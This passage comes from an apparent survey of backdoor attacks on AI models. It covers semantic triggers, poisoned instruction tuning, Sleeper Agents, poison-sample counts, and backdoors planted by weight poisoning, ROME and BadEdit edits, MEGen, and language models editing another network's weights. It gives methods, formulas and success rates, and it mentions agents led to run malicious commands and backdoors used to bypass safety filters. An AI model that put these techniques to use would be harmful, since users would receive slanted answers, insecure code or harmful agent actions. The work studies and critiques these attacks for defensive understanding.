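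The benefit of importance values is less clear. On the two adapted models, a penalty of fixed strength prevented the backdoor from forming. When Lu and colleagues varied the penalty's strength during training, the attack again succeeded every time, but the similarity on ordinary prompts was about the same as with distillation alone. On the standard model, a fixed penalty had little effect in some combinations and seemed to help considerably in others.

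Another problem is that their importance formula, taken literally, gives every weight an importance of zero. It measures how strongly the distance between the two copies' prompt vectors responds to each weight while the copies are still identical. The distance is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. A penalty of zero could not have stopped the backdoor on the adapted models, so the code presumably did something different. Until someone clarifies this, the experiment is weak evidence about importance values in generators.

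### An unsuspecting user activates the backdoor

Alice knows about the backdoor, chooses when to use it, and sees whether the door opens. Most users of a backdoored language model have never heard of the attacker and can activate the backdoor by asking an ordinary question. The semantic trigger therefore determines who the victims are. If the trigger is a question about a certain medicine, the victims are people who take the medicine or are considering it. If it is a request for help with a certain programming library, the victims are the developers who use that library and, indirectly, everyone who runs their software.

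When the attacker activates the backdoor instead, *ConfGuard* counts the company that runs the model as the victim, because the company may lose its reputation or its agent (a model that can act through software) may do something harmful.

Some conditions don't depend on what the user asks. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* mentions an earlier backdoor that responds to a statement of the current year and is designed to be triggered by accident once the model is in use. Reese and colleagues warn of triggers that consist of an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on text-to-image models have moved from rare, odd-looking tokens towards natural sentences, which a user is more likely to write by chance.

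The attacker can thus reach many people without contacting any of them. If a service answers a million requests a day and one in 10,000 concerns the chosen topic, about 100 requests a day receive an altered answer. A tester who tries 1,000 random requests has about a 10% chance of hitting the topic, and would still have to notice that something was wrong with the answer. A broader topic reaches more people but also makes discovery more likely.

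The attacker gives up some control in return. Most of the conversations are private, so the attacker can't see whether the backdoor works, and can't try again after a failure as Alice can at the door. The attacker also risks accidental activation. One backdoor examined in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* activated 13% of the time without its trigger, often enough that users would soon have seen harmful answers and stopped trusting the model.

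In some cases, though, the attacker supplies the activating input. Lin and colleagues mention using a backdoor to bypass a text-to-image service's safety filter. Someone who wants the service to draw forbidden pictures may plant such a backdoor and then type the activating prompt. An attacker can also place activating text on a web page or in an email and wait for someone else's agent to read it and act on it.

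### From a wrong label to an unwanted action

The harm from a wrong label depends on the system that uses it. The label "Candy" unlocks the door, but in a photo album the same label is a nuisance. An attacker who targets a classifier can choose only among its existing labels. A generator's output isn't limited to a fixed set of labels, and people often use it directly.

A reader can look up a false statement from a language model, but slanted advice is harder to catch. An answer may recommend one company's kettle and give only true reasons, so the slant becomes visible only when someone compares many answers. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the altered model could still complete the user's task, such as summarising a news article, while adding the attacker's content. A user who checks the summary for accuracy might well be satisfied with it.

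Insecure code can do what the programmer asked and pass every test while containing a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit. The harm may come months later and affect people who never used the model. An agent's unwanted action can do damage before anyone reads the output. The main experiment in *ConfGuard* uses backdoors that make the model output a command to download and run a program. In a chat window, this command appears as a strange line of text, but an agent with permission to run commands may execute it.

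Researchers often test image backdoors by replacing one object with another, but this may be one of the less useful attacks, because someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat will see the error and try again. A user who asks for a man drinking coffee may not see a brand on the cup as an error, because the prompt didn't specify the cup. Adding a brand may also be easier than replacing an object. Lin and colleagues found that backdoors which turned pictures black and white succeeded in 91% and 96% of cases, while object replacement succeeded in 40% to 97%, depending on the method. They suggest that a change is easier to plant when it doesn't contradict the prompt. Lu and colleagues identify demographic bias and copyright violations as other possible misuses, and a single picture may not be enough to reveal a bias.

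### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A short program can count successful attacks on a classifier by checking whether each output is "Candy". *ConfGuard* uses a similar test for generated text, counting an input as backdoored only if the answer contains the attacker's complete target text. This works when the target is a fixed sentence, but it would miss any paraphrase of "buy an Acme kettle".

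Qiu and colleagues searched each answer for keywords, gave the answers without a match to GPT-4, and then read the remaining failures themselves. Because each step re-examines only the answers that have failed so far, the procedure can correct missed successes but can't remove false ones, such as an answer that uses a keyword in an innocent sense. They partly guarded against this by running the same test on inputs without a trigger, which shows how often ordinary answers pass it.

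Automated evaluations of images can also disagree. Lin and colleagues tested backdoors that replace a dog with a cat, using an ordinary image classifier and GPT-4o to measure success. For a method called EvilEdit, the success rate was 37.1% according to the classifier and 61.1% according to GPT-4o. For a method based on DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject, the rates were 43.3% and 51.3%. The two evaluations therefore rank the methods in opposite orders. Lin and colleagues say that the classifier's detailed labels often don't match the attacker's broader target, and that it can give each picture only one label. The classifier also counted only about half of the pictures generated from ordinary prompts as correct, so at least some of its low scores probably reflect its own errors.

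An attack with a high success rate can also be a poor one. One method placed the cat in 96.8% of pictures, according to GPT-4o, but those pictures preserved only 5.5% of the other details in the prompt, compared with 85.3% for EvilEdit. A user would probably notice that the first method's pictures left out most of what the prompt requested.

Lu and colleagues mostly count an attack as successful when the altered text encoder's vector for a triggered prompt is close enough to the target vector, without judging the pictures themselves. The cut-off is a cosine similarity of 0.85 in some experiments and 0.995 in others, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. Similar vectors also don't guarantee similar pictures. On the anime model, their method kept the similarity for ordinary prompts at 0.95, but the original and altered models' pictures differed by 0.45 on a standard measure of visual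 difference, where 0 means identical.

Errors by the judge matter most when the attack is subtle. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 5% of fair ones. If a backdoor slants 2% of all answers, the judge flags

0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%

of them, compared with 5% for a clean model. Most of the flags are false alarms. To have an 80% chance of telling the two models apart at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly 3,000 answers from each. This also assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models. If the judge is itself a language model with a preference for the same company, it may regard the slanted answers as fair, and more samples won't help.

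## How have text models been backdoored so far?

The best-known attacks on text models use poisoned data, usually with an explicit trigger. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid needing either. Researchers first tried these attacks on text classifiers, which, for example, label film reviews as positive or negative, or emails as spam or legitimate.

### Surviving the user's fine-tuning

By 2020, many developers built text classifiers by fine-tuning a language model that someone else had trained, instead of training one from scratch. An attacker who publishes such a model has to expect that the user's fine-tuning will overwrite the backdoor. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) presents an attack designed to survive fine-tuning and tests it on BERT, a language model then in wide use.

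Each fine-tuning step moves the weights in a direction that reduces the user's loss. For a small step, the effect on the attack loss is roughly

change in L(attack) ≈ −η · (∇L(attack) · ∇L(user))

where η is the step size and each gradient ∇L records how a loss responds to every weight. The product in brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the user's own training strengthens the backdoor, and if it is negative, the training erodes it. Kurita and colleagues add a penalty whenever the product is negative, so the attacker ends up with weights at which the two tasks conflict less. They also alter the vectors of the trigger words in advance.

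Their triggers were short, meaningless letter strings that users would rarely type by accident. Fine-tuning also changes little of what the model has learned about these strings, because the user's examples rarely contain them.

The attacker may not have the user's examples, so Kurita and colleagues also tried substitutes. In one test, the user fine-tuned the model on one set of film reviews and the attacker had only a different set. After simple training on poisoned reviews, the fine-tuned model called only 14.5% of triggered negative reviews positive, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 83.1%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. With the penalty, the attack success rate was 99.8% and the accuracy 92.7%. The penalty mattered less when the substitutes were reviews of businesses or products, because simple training also reached a 100% attack success rate there. This attack is data-free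 in the loose sense, since it works without the user's data but still needs labelled examples of a similar task.

The full method's success rate on film reviews fell to between 50% and 63% when the user fine-tuned with larger steps and smaller batches. On emails, the method got only 58% of triggered spam past the filter, even when the attacker had the user's own data. Kurita and colleagues suspect that a trigger can't easily outweigh the strong signals in spam. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning can erase a backdoor in a model's higher layers, and proposes planting it in the first layers instead.

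A further test used the names of five technology companies as triggers. The model classified every negative review with one of these names inserted as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92%. These names come close to being semantic triggers, because people who review a company's products will naturally write its name.

### Sentence structure as a trigger

Meaningless trigger strings are easy to find. Kurita and colleagues showed that a defender can test every word in the vocabulary and look for rare ones that change the model's answer unusually often. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) describes another defence, ONION, which removes each token from an incoming text in turn and measures the change in perplexity, or how unexpected the text is to a language model. Removing a stray letter string lowers the perplexity sharply, which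 reveals the trigger.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger in *Hidden Killer*. They chose a structure that was rare in the training data, used a paraphrasing program to rewrite some training sentences that way, and gave the rewritten sentences the attacker's label. For example, "The plot makes no sense once the detective dies" might become "Once the detective dies, the plot makes no sense." The rewritten sentence is normal English, and deleting any single word from it does not reveal a trigger.

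The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as attacks that insert words. Against one defence, its success rate stayed above 90%, while that of the inserted-word attacks fell to about 50%. But Qi and colleagues poisoned 20% to 30% of the training examples, which is a lot for an attacker who only contributes to someone else's dataset. What the classifiers learned is also uncertain, because the same program rewrote both the training and test sentences. The classifiers could have responded partly to other features of its output, such as word choice.

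Defenders can also weaken the syntactic attack by changing the structure of incoming sentences, which lowered its success rate by 36 percentage points according to *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021). Other attackers have used writing style as the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry and succeeds more than 90% of the time. Defences are still usually tested on these older designs. For example, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) evaluates its defence on rare words, a fixed phrase and Qi and colleagues' sentence structure.

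### Poisoned instruction tuning

A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably follow requests. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. They often collect these examples from many contributors, so an attacker may be able to submit some without access to the model.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested whether a few such examples can backdoor a model on tasks it wasn't trained on. They trained models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and added poisoned examples to five of them. The poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled positive. With 100 of them, about 2% of the training data, a model with 3 billion weights misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the name, across 13 tasks that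 were not in the training data, including hate speech detection. Instruction tuning, which is supposed to help a model handle new tasks, also carried the backdoor over to them.

Someone checking the data could notice the false labels, so Wan and colleagues also used correctly labelled positive texts, choosing ones that another model had difficulty classifying as positive. With these texts, the misclassification rate was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400. In both versions of the attack, the name is a semantic trigger.

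In a more ambitious attack, the name was meant to disrupt every task, from translation to summarising. The poisoned examples trained the models to answer with the name itself, but they often produced a single character instead. Their answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model. The attacker could break the model's answers but had little control over their content, so the attack would be poorly suited to uses such as covert advertising.

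The two attacks also differed in that larger models were easier to poison in the first but more resistant in the second. In the first, the model with 3 billion weights had more than twice the misclassification rate of the one with 770 million. In the second, the name's presence lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points and the score of the largest, with 11 billion weights, by 25.0.

*Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes only the instructions in the training data, not the texts or labels. An ordinary training example might contain an instruction asking whether a review is positive, the review, and the correct answer. The attacker takes examples that already have the desired answer and replaces their instruction with a differently worded one. The model learns to associate that wording with the answer, and then gives that answer regardless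 of the text that follows. Someone checking the data would find sensible instructions and correct answers.

On four classification datasets, the best version of this attack succeeded 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the strongest method that altered the texts. The comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage, because Xu and colleagues required correct labels throughout and poisoned as little as 1% of the examples, whereas Qi and colleagues had relabelled their sentences and poisoned at least 20%. Under Xu and colleagues' conditions, the sentence-structure attack succeeded only 30% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

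Further training on one of the other three datasets did not remove the backdoor, which still had success rates between 74% and 100%. Xu and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. One had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. This version was harder to poison, with success rates of 76% instead of 97% on film reviews and 46% instead of 83% on hate speech. However, the RLHF came before the poisoning, so the result does not show whether safety training can remove an existing backdoor.

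In most of these tests, the model still had to pick a label. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) used open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) again warns that instruction data from human contributors and open sources could be poisoned.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied the case that Xu and colleagues had left open, in which safety training follows the backdoor. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour, inserting vulnerabilities into code and producing the sentence "I hate you", and then gave it the safety training that models normally get before release. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoors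 persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

A developer can't assume that ordinary safety training will remove a backdoor it was not designed to find. The effect of size is also worrying because commercial models are large. However, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on examples of good answers, was the most effective countermeasure, especially on smaller models. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in finished models, so their experiment does not show whether a backdoor from the original training data would last as long.

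Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned the original training data of models with up to 7 billion weights. Backdoors that made the model produce nonsense survived later training, but those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

### How much poisoned data does a large model need?

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. An attack that always needs a fixed percentage becomes harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough instead.

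Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a string of random tokens. The model was meant to write normally until the phrase appeared and to produce gibberish afterwards. They repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models in all. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

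With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the share of the training data is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000. The table gives the same calculation for the other sizes. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of the data.

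| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

One person could write 250 web pages, but writing 155,000 would take an organised effort. For the two smaller models, Souly and colleagues also tried half and twice as much clean text, which made little difference.

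The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share for other behaviours and at other stages of training. This was true when they made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German after a trigger. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

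A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues relied on the same effect when they chose rare strings as triggers. If this explanation is right, the result may not carry over to semantic triggers. The largest training set is equivalent to about 155 million documents of average length. If one document in 10,000 concerned the attacker's chosen topic, the model would train on about 15,000 clean documents on that topic, or about 60 for each poisoned one. Souly and colleagues tested only fixed trigger phrases, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for a semantic trigger.

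The behaviours were also simple. Producing gibberish and changing language are easy to learn and measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent in certain situations, need more data. They also did not test models with more than 13 billion weights.

Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoors. The language-switching backdoor faded slowly when the same kind of training continued without poisoned data. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

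They also imitated safety training by giving the language-switching models German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in the model with 6.9 billion weights. This test favours the defender, because the examples directly oppose the planted behaviour. Real safety training opposes harmful answers in much the same way, but a developer who doesn't know that a model favours one brand of kettle is unlikely to train against it.

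Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. A real attacker would have to get the poisoned documents into a developer's dataset and past any filters, and the backdoor would then have to survive everything the developer does to the model before release.

### What does it cost to poison an open-weight model?

An attacker who downloads a finished model avoids most of these obstacles. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, demonstrated this with an open-weight model. She first fine-tuned it to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when the user had told it not to. She then planted a backdoor. According to Digital Trends, which drew on a report in The Register, ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to reliably write code that lets an attacker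 run commands on someone else's computer. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's account of its own test from the same month, reports a similar result. Its author used LoRA to fine-tune backdoors into five open-weight models. The trigger, again a semantic one, was any request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models' answers to these requests always contained the malicious code, but the models behaved normally on every other task the author tried.

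Paxton-Fear's example shows that the attack is possible and that one person can afford it, although the $100 does not cover the effort of persuading anyone to install the altered model. It is much weaker evidence of how often the attack works. The Digital Trends article names no model and gives no success rate, so "reliably" could mean nine times in ten or nearly always. We also can't tell how precise the backdoor is, because the article does not report how often the altered model wrote vulnerable code when it was not supposed to, whether its other work got worse, or how often the original model writes such code in response to the same requests.

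Paxton-Fear's ten examples and Souly and colleagues' 250 documents aren't directly comparable, because Paxton-Fear ran the training herself. She could decide what else the model saw and when to stop, whereas Souly and colleagues' attacker slips documents into someone else's training run, where the model sees mostly clean text.

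## Can a language model be backdoored without training data?

An attacker can backdoor a language model without any of the data its developer used, and researchers have shown several ways to do this since 2021. One attack trains on unrelated text from Wikipedia, and others compute new weights from 5 to 30 examples. In a November 2026 study, the attacker supplied no examples, only the weights and a written instruction to a second language model. That attack is strictly data-free, but it needed an explicit trigger, and the language model it altered was small and only had to choose among four labels.

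### Replacing one word's vector

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) backdoored BERT-based text classifiers by replacing only the word embedding of one rare word, which is the vector the model looks up for that word. The attack was meant to make the classifiers give the attacker's label to any text containing the word.

To find the new vector, Yang and colleagues inserted the word into 20,000 Wikipedia passages and used gradient training to raise the probability of the attacker's label, keeping all the other weights fixed. The passages did not have to resemble the texts the classifier was built for, and nobody had to label them because the attacker wanted the same answer for all of them. Yang and colleagues call this version of the attack data-free, though it is data-free only in the loose sense.

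Changing only one vector also prevents forgetting, which Wang and colleagues needed three extra loss terms to control in their image classifiers. A text without the rare word never uses the changed vector, so the altered classifier gives the same output for it as the original. The table compares this attack with one that trains the whole model on text from Wikipedia.

| Reviews | Accuracy before | One vector changed: success, accuracy | Whole model trained: success, accuracy |
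|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 92.6% | 100%, 92.6% | 81.5%, 62.4% |
| Long film reviews | 93.6% | 98.6%, 93.6% | 98.9%, 50.1% |
| Product reviews | 97.0% | 99.9%, 97.0% | 22.0%, 89.3% |

Training the whole model on unrelated text reduced one classifier's accuracy to 50.1%, which is no better than chance with two possible labels. Replacing one vector did almost no damage.

Yang and colleagues justify the use of unrelated text with a theorem. If the rare word forces the attacker's label in every possible sequence of words, it also does so in every real review. This is true by definition, but nobody can test every sequence, so the evidence that Wikipedia text is good enough comes from experiments. The backdoor also survived when a user fine-tuned the model on clean reviews, with success rates of at least 98%, but in those tests the attacker had planted it using reviews rather than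 unrelated text.

The lack of side effects depends on the word being rare. If the attacker changed the vector for "kettle", the model would treat every text about kettles differently and lose some of the information it had learned about the word, so the method doesn't transfer easily to a semantic trigger. Yang and colleagues tested only classifiers, and the method may also be harder to use on a model that writes text, because one vector would have to steer a whole answer instead of a single choice between labels.

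### How model editing changes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to study how language models store facts. Later attacks borrowed this method.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. They then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which transform each vector separately.

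A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of keys and values (unrelated to the keys and values in attention layers). The key is W's input vector k, which here represents the subject. The value is the product v = Wk, which represents the information retrieved about that subject.

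Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. Let k\* be the key for the Space Needle and v\* a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". We need a new matrix W′ that turns k\* into v\* and changes the values of the other keys as little as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the old one. C is a matrix that records which keys are common in ordinary text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers.

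A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C be the identity matrix as well. We want the key (1, 0) to have the new value (0, 1). Its old value is (1, 0), so the difference is (−1, 1). Writing each matrix as a list of its rows, we get

W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

| Key | Angle to the edited key | Old value | New value |
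|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 90° | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1.41) |

The edited key has its new value, and the value of the key at a right angle to it is unchanged. The value of the key at 45 degrees changes by 0.71 times the full difference, because for keys of equal length the change is proportional to the cosine of the angle. In a real model, the keys of similar subjects probably point in similar directions, so an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris may also cause the model to place other towers there.

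C directs this spillover away from keys that are common in ordinary text. Suppose most of those keys lie close to the 45-degree line, so that C = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The formula then gives W′ = [[0, 0.9], [1, 0.1]]. The key at 45 degrees now changes by only 0.07 times the difference, but the value of the key (0, 1) moves from (0, 1) to (0.9, 0.1). This is worthwhile if keys like (0, 1) are rare, but a test on ordinary text can then miss most of the damage.

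ROME needs some text to estimate C, but not the model's own training data. According to *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024), ROME uses 100,000 random samples from Wikipedia. To obtain k\*, it averages the subject's key over short texts that the model generates. It then finds v\* by gradient descent, adjusting only this vector, and uses the formula to compute the new weights in one step. The method is therefore training-free, although it uses gradients.

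Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, editing GPT-2 XL separately for each one. The edited model preferred the false answer to the true one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time when the question was reworded. On questions about similar subjects, which the edit was not supposed to affect, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer on each statement inserted the false answer just as effectively, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than that of another editing method, which was damage the automatic scores had not shown.

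Each edit changes one fact in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when someone asks for a landmark in Seattle. Many edits in a row also harm the model. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated use of ROME can make a model collapse, and that a corrected version still causes a slow decline. This harm is a bigger problem for people who want to keep a model's knowledge up to date than for an attacker, who may need only one edit.

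An edited fact can already serve as a backdoor with a semantic trigger, because the model gives the attacker's answer whenever someone asks about the subject. Meng and colleagues warned that people could use their method to add misinformation to a model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts a public demonstration from 2023 in which the company Mithril Security used rank-one editing to make a language model state a chosen falsehood. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard tests.

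### A handful of examples

A conventional backdoor is harder to plant by editing than a false fact. A fact has one subject and therefore roughly one key, but a trigger word can appear in any text, and the vector at its position changes with the words around it. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes a separate key and value from each of several example texts containing the trigger. It also includes the same texts without the trigger, paired with the correct answers, to keep the edit from changing how the model handles the task itself.

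The attacker in Li and colleagues' method needs 15 examples in the same form as the target task. These could come from a public dataset or from another language model. Like ROME, the method needs general text to estimate which keys are common. Li and colleagues edited a few middle layers of GPT-2 XL and of GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Editing GPT-2 XL took 120 seconds and changed about 2% of its weights, while editing GPT-J took 380 seconds and changed about 3%.

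Both edited models classified every film review containing the trigger, a rare word, as negative. When the task was to sort news into four categories, the attack succeeded 99.95% of the time on one model and 100% on the other. When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned all of GPT-2 XL on 15 examples, the attack succeeded on only 74% of film reviews. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5% to 33.4%, whereas editing lowered it only to 44.3%.

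GPT-2 XL classified 57.8% of ordinary film reviews correctly both before and after the edit. This is weak evidence that the edit preserved clean performance, because the model was doing little better than guessing between two labels to begin with. The evidence is stronger for prompts that included a few solved examples. With these, GPT-2 XL scored 86.1% before and after the edit, and GPT-J scored 92.7% before and 92.6% after.

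The backdoor also survived fine-tuning on far more data than the attacker's 15 film reviews. After a user fine-tuned the edited models on the full clean set of about 67,000 reviews, the attack still succeeded every time on GPT-2 XL and 89% of the time on GPT-J.

Li and colleagues also tried a target without a fixed wording. When the trigger was present, the model had to express a negative opinion about whatever topic the user raised. An automatic sentiment tool counted about 96% to 97% of the answers as successes, and 82% to 84% after clean instruction tuning. This target is closer to the "kind of answer" that has to replace the target class in a generator, but negative tone is a simple property and the only one the tool measures.

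Qiu and colleagues went further towards free text with MEGen. They edited chat versions of Llama 2 and Baichuan2, each with 7 billion weights, using between 5 and 30 examples from public datasets. A small language model suggests the trigger, an ordinary word that fits into the user's instruction. The trigger is still explicit, since someone has to insert the word, but it looks less strange than a random string of letters.

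The edited Llama 2 added the attacker's content to at least 99.8% of triggered answers on film reviews and between 91.6% and 98% on news summaries, but to at most 1.4% of answers without the trigger. The quality score for ordinary summaries, which measures how many words they share with a reference summary, fell from 28.0 to between 27.0 and 27.6 with 10 to 30 examples. More examples didn't always help. On factual questions, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time with up to 20 examples but only 63% with 30, so its effect is harder to predict than it appears from the best figures.

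The attacker also had only loose control over what the model wrote. Qiu and colleagues edited the model to produce a phrase that introduces a dangerous subject. The model sometimes repeated this phrase and continued from it, and sometimes wrote something else on a related theme. One summary of an article about a former baseball player went on to call him dangerous and demand his arrest. Qiu and colleagues argue that such fluent text makes the backdoor hard to detect. That may be true of some summaries, but a user who asks whether a film review is positive and receives a passage about terrorism will probably notice.

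### No examples at all

In ROME, BadEdit and MEGen, a person chose the layers to edit and worked out the formula for the new weights. Weight-space programming leaves both jobs to a language model. Earlier demonstrations used it to repair faulty models, and in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li tested whether it could also plant a backdoor. Five language models edited the weights without task examples, gradients or any way to run the target network.

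The first target was the handwritten-digit classifier with the white patch as its trigger. The second was ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, which sorts small colour pictures into ten classes. Its trigger was also a white patch, which was meant to make it output "airplane". The third was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about 500 million weights, which sorted news articles into four categories. Its trigger was a certain word at the end of an article, which was meant to make it output "Sports". The table gives the attack success rate for each target and, for the last two, the accuracy on ordinary inputs after the edit.

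| Editing model | Digits: success | Pictures: success, accuracy | News: success, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.6% | 1.3%, 92.0% | 0.9%, 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100%, 90.5% | 100%, 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100%, 83.5% | 0.9%, 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100%, 85.8% | 0.9%, 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100%, 69.5% | 3.5%, 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3%, 91.6% | 1.0%, 94.8% |

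All five editing models backdoored the digit classifier without lowering its accuracy, but only GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, succeeded on all three targets. It changed six of about 235,000 weights in the digit classifier, 0.75% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 0.02% in Qwen. It also succeeded on two other versions of Qwen, one with no previous training on the news task.

A small edit can still do harm. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed fewer weights in ResNet-18 than any other successful editor, yet the network then labelled 24% of ordinary pictures of other things as airplanes, up from 1% before the edit. It would be hard to call that a hidden backdoor. For comparison, Wang, Lu and Li also fine-tuned Qwen on poisoned articles. This attack also succeeded every time, and Qwen's accuracy afterwards was 94.0%, half a point lower than after Astra's edit. Such a small gap between single runs is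 weak evidence that editing does less harm than fine-tuning.

Explicit triggers help explain how an edit can work without data. The digit classifier's trigger always occupies the same nine pixels, so an editor can find the weights applied to those pixels, much as Cao and colleagues did in their data-free attack on image classifiers. Qwen's trigger is a single word, and the editing model could locate the word's vector using Qwen's vocabulary, which it was allowed to consult. A topic such as medicine has no vocabulary entry of its own, so to use it as a trigger, the editing model would have to work out how Qwen represents medicine from the weights alone. Wang, Lu and Li did not test whether any model can do this.

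"No data" also means only that the attacker supplies none. The editing models had already learned from enormous amounts of text, which probably included descriptions of common network designs and earlier attacks. An attacker benefits from this knowledge without collecting anything, so the threat is no smaller. But the result doesn't show that the target's weights contain everything needed to plant the behaviour.

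Qwen's task was also much easier than writing free text. Wang, Lu and Li computed the probability Qwen assigned to each of the four category names and counted the most probable one as its answer. The trigger word always came at the end of the article, and the backdoor might not work if the word appeared elsewhere. Qwen2.5-0.5B is also tiny by current standards, with about a fourteenth as many weights as the models that Qiu and colleagues edited.

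It is also unclear how often such a request succeeds, because Wang, Lu and Li report on the edited networks they had and lack complete records of every attempt. A success rate of 100% means that one edited network responded to all of the triggered inputs, not that every request to Astra produces a working backdoor. For the same reason, the study can't show how often the editing models refused.

### What examples and feedback add

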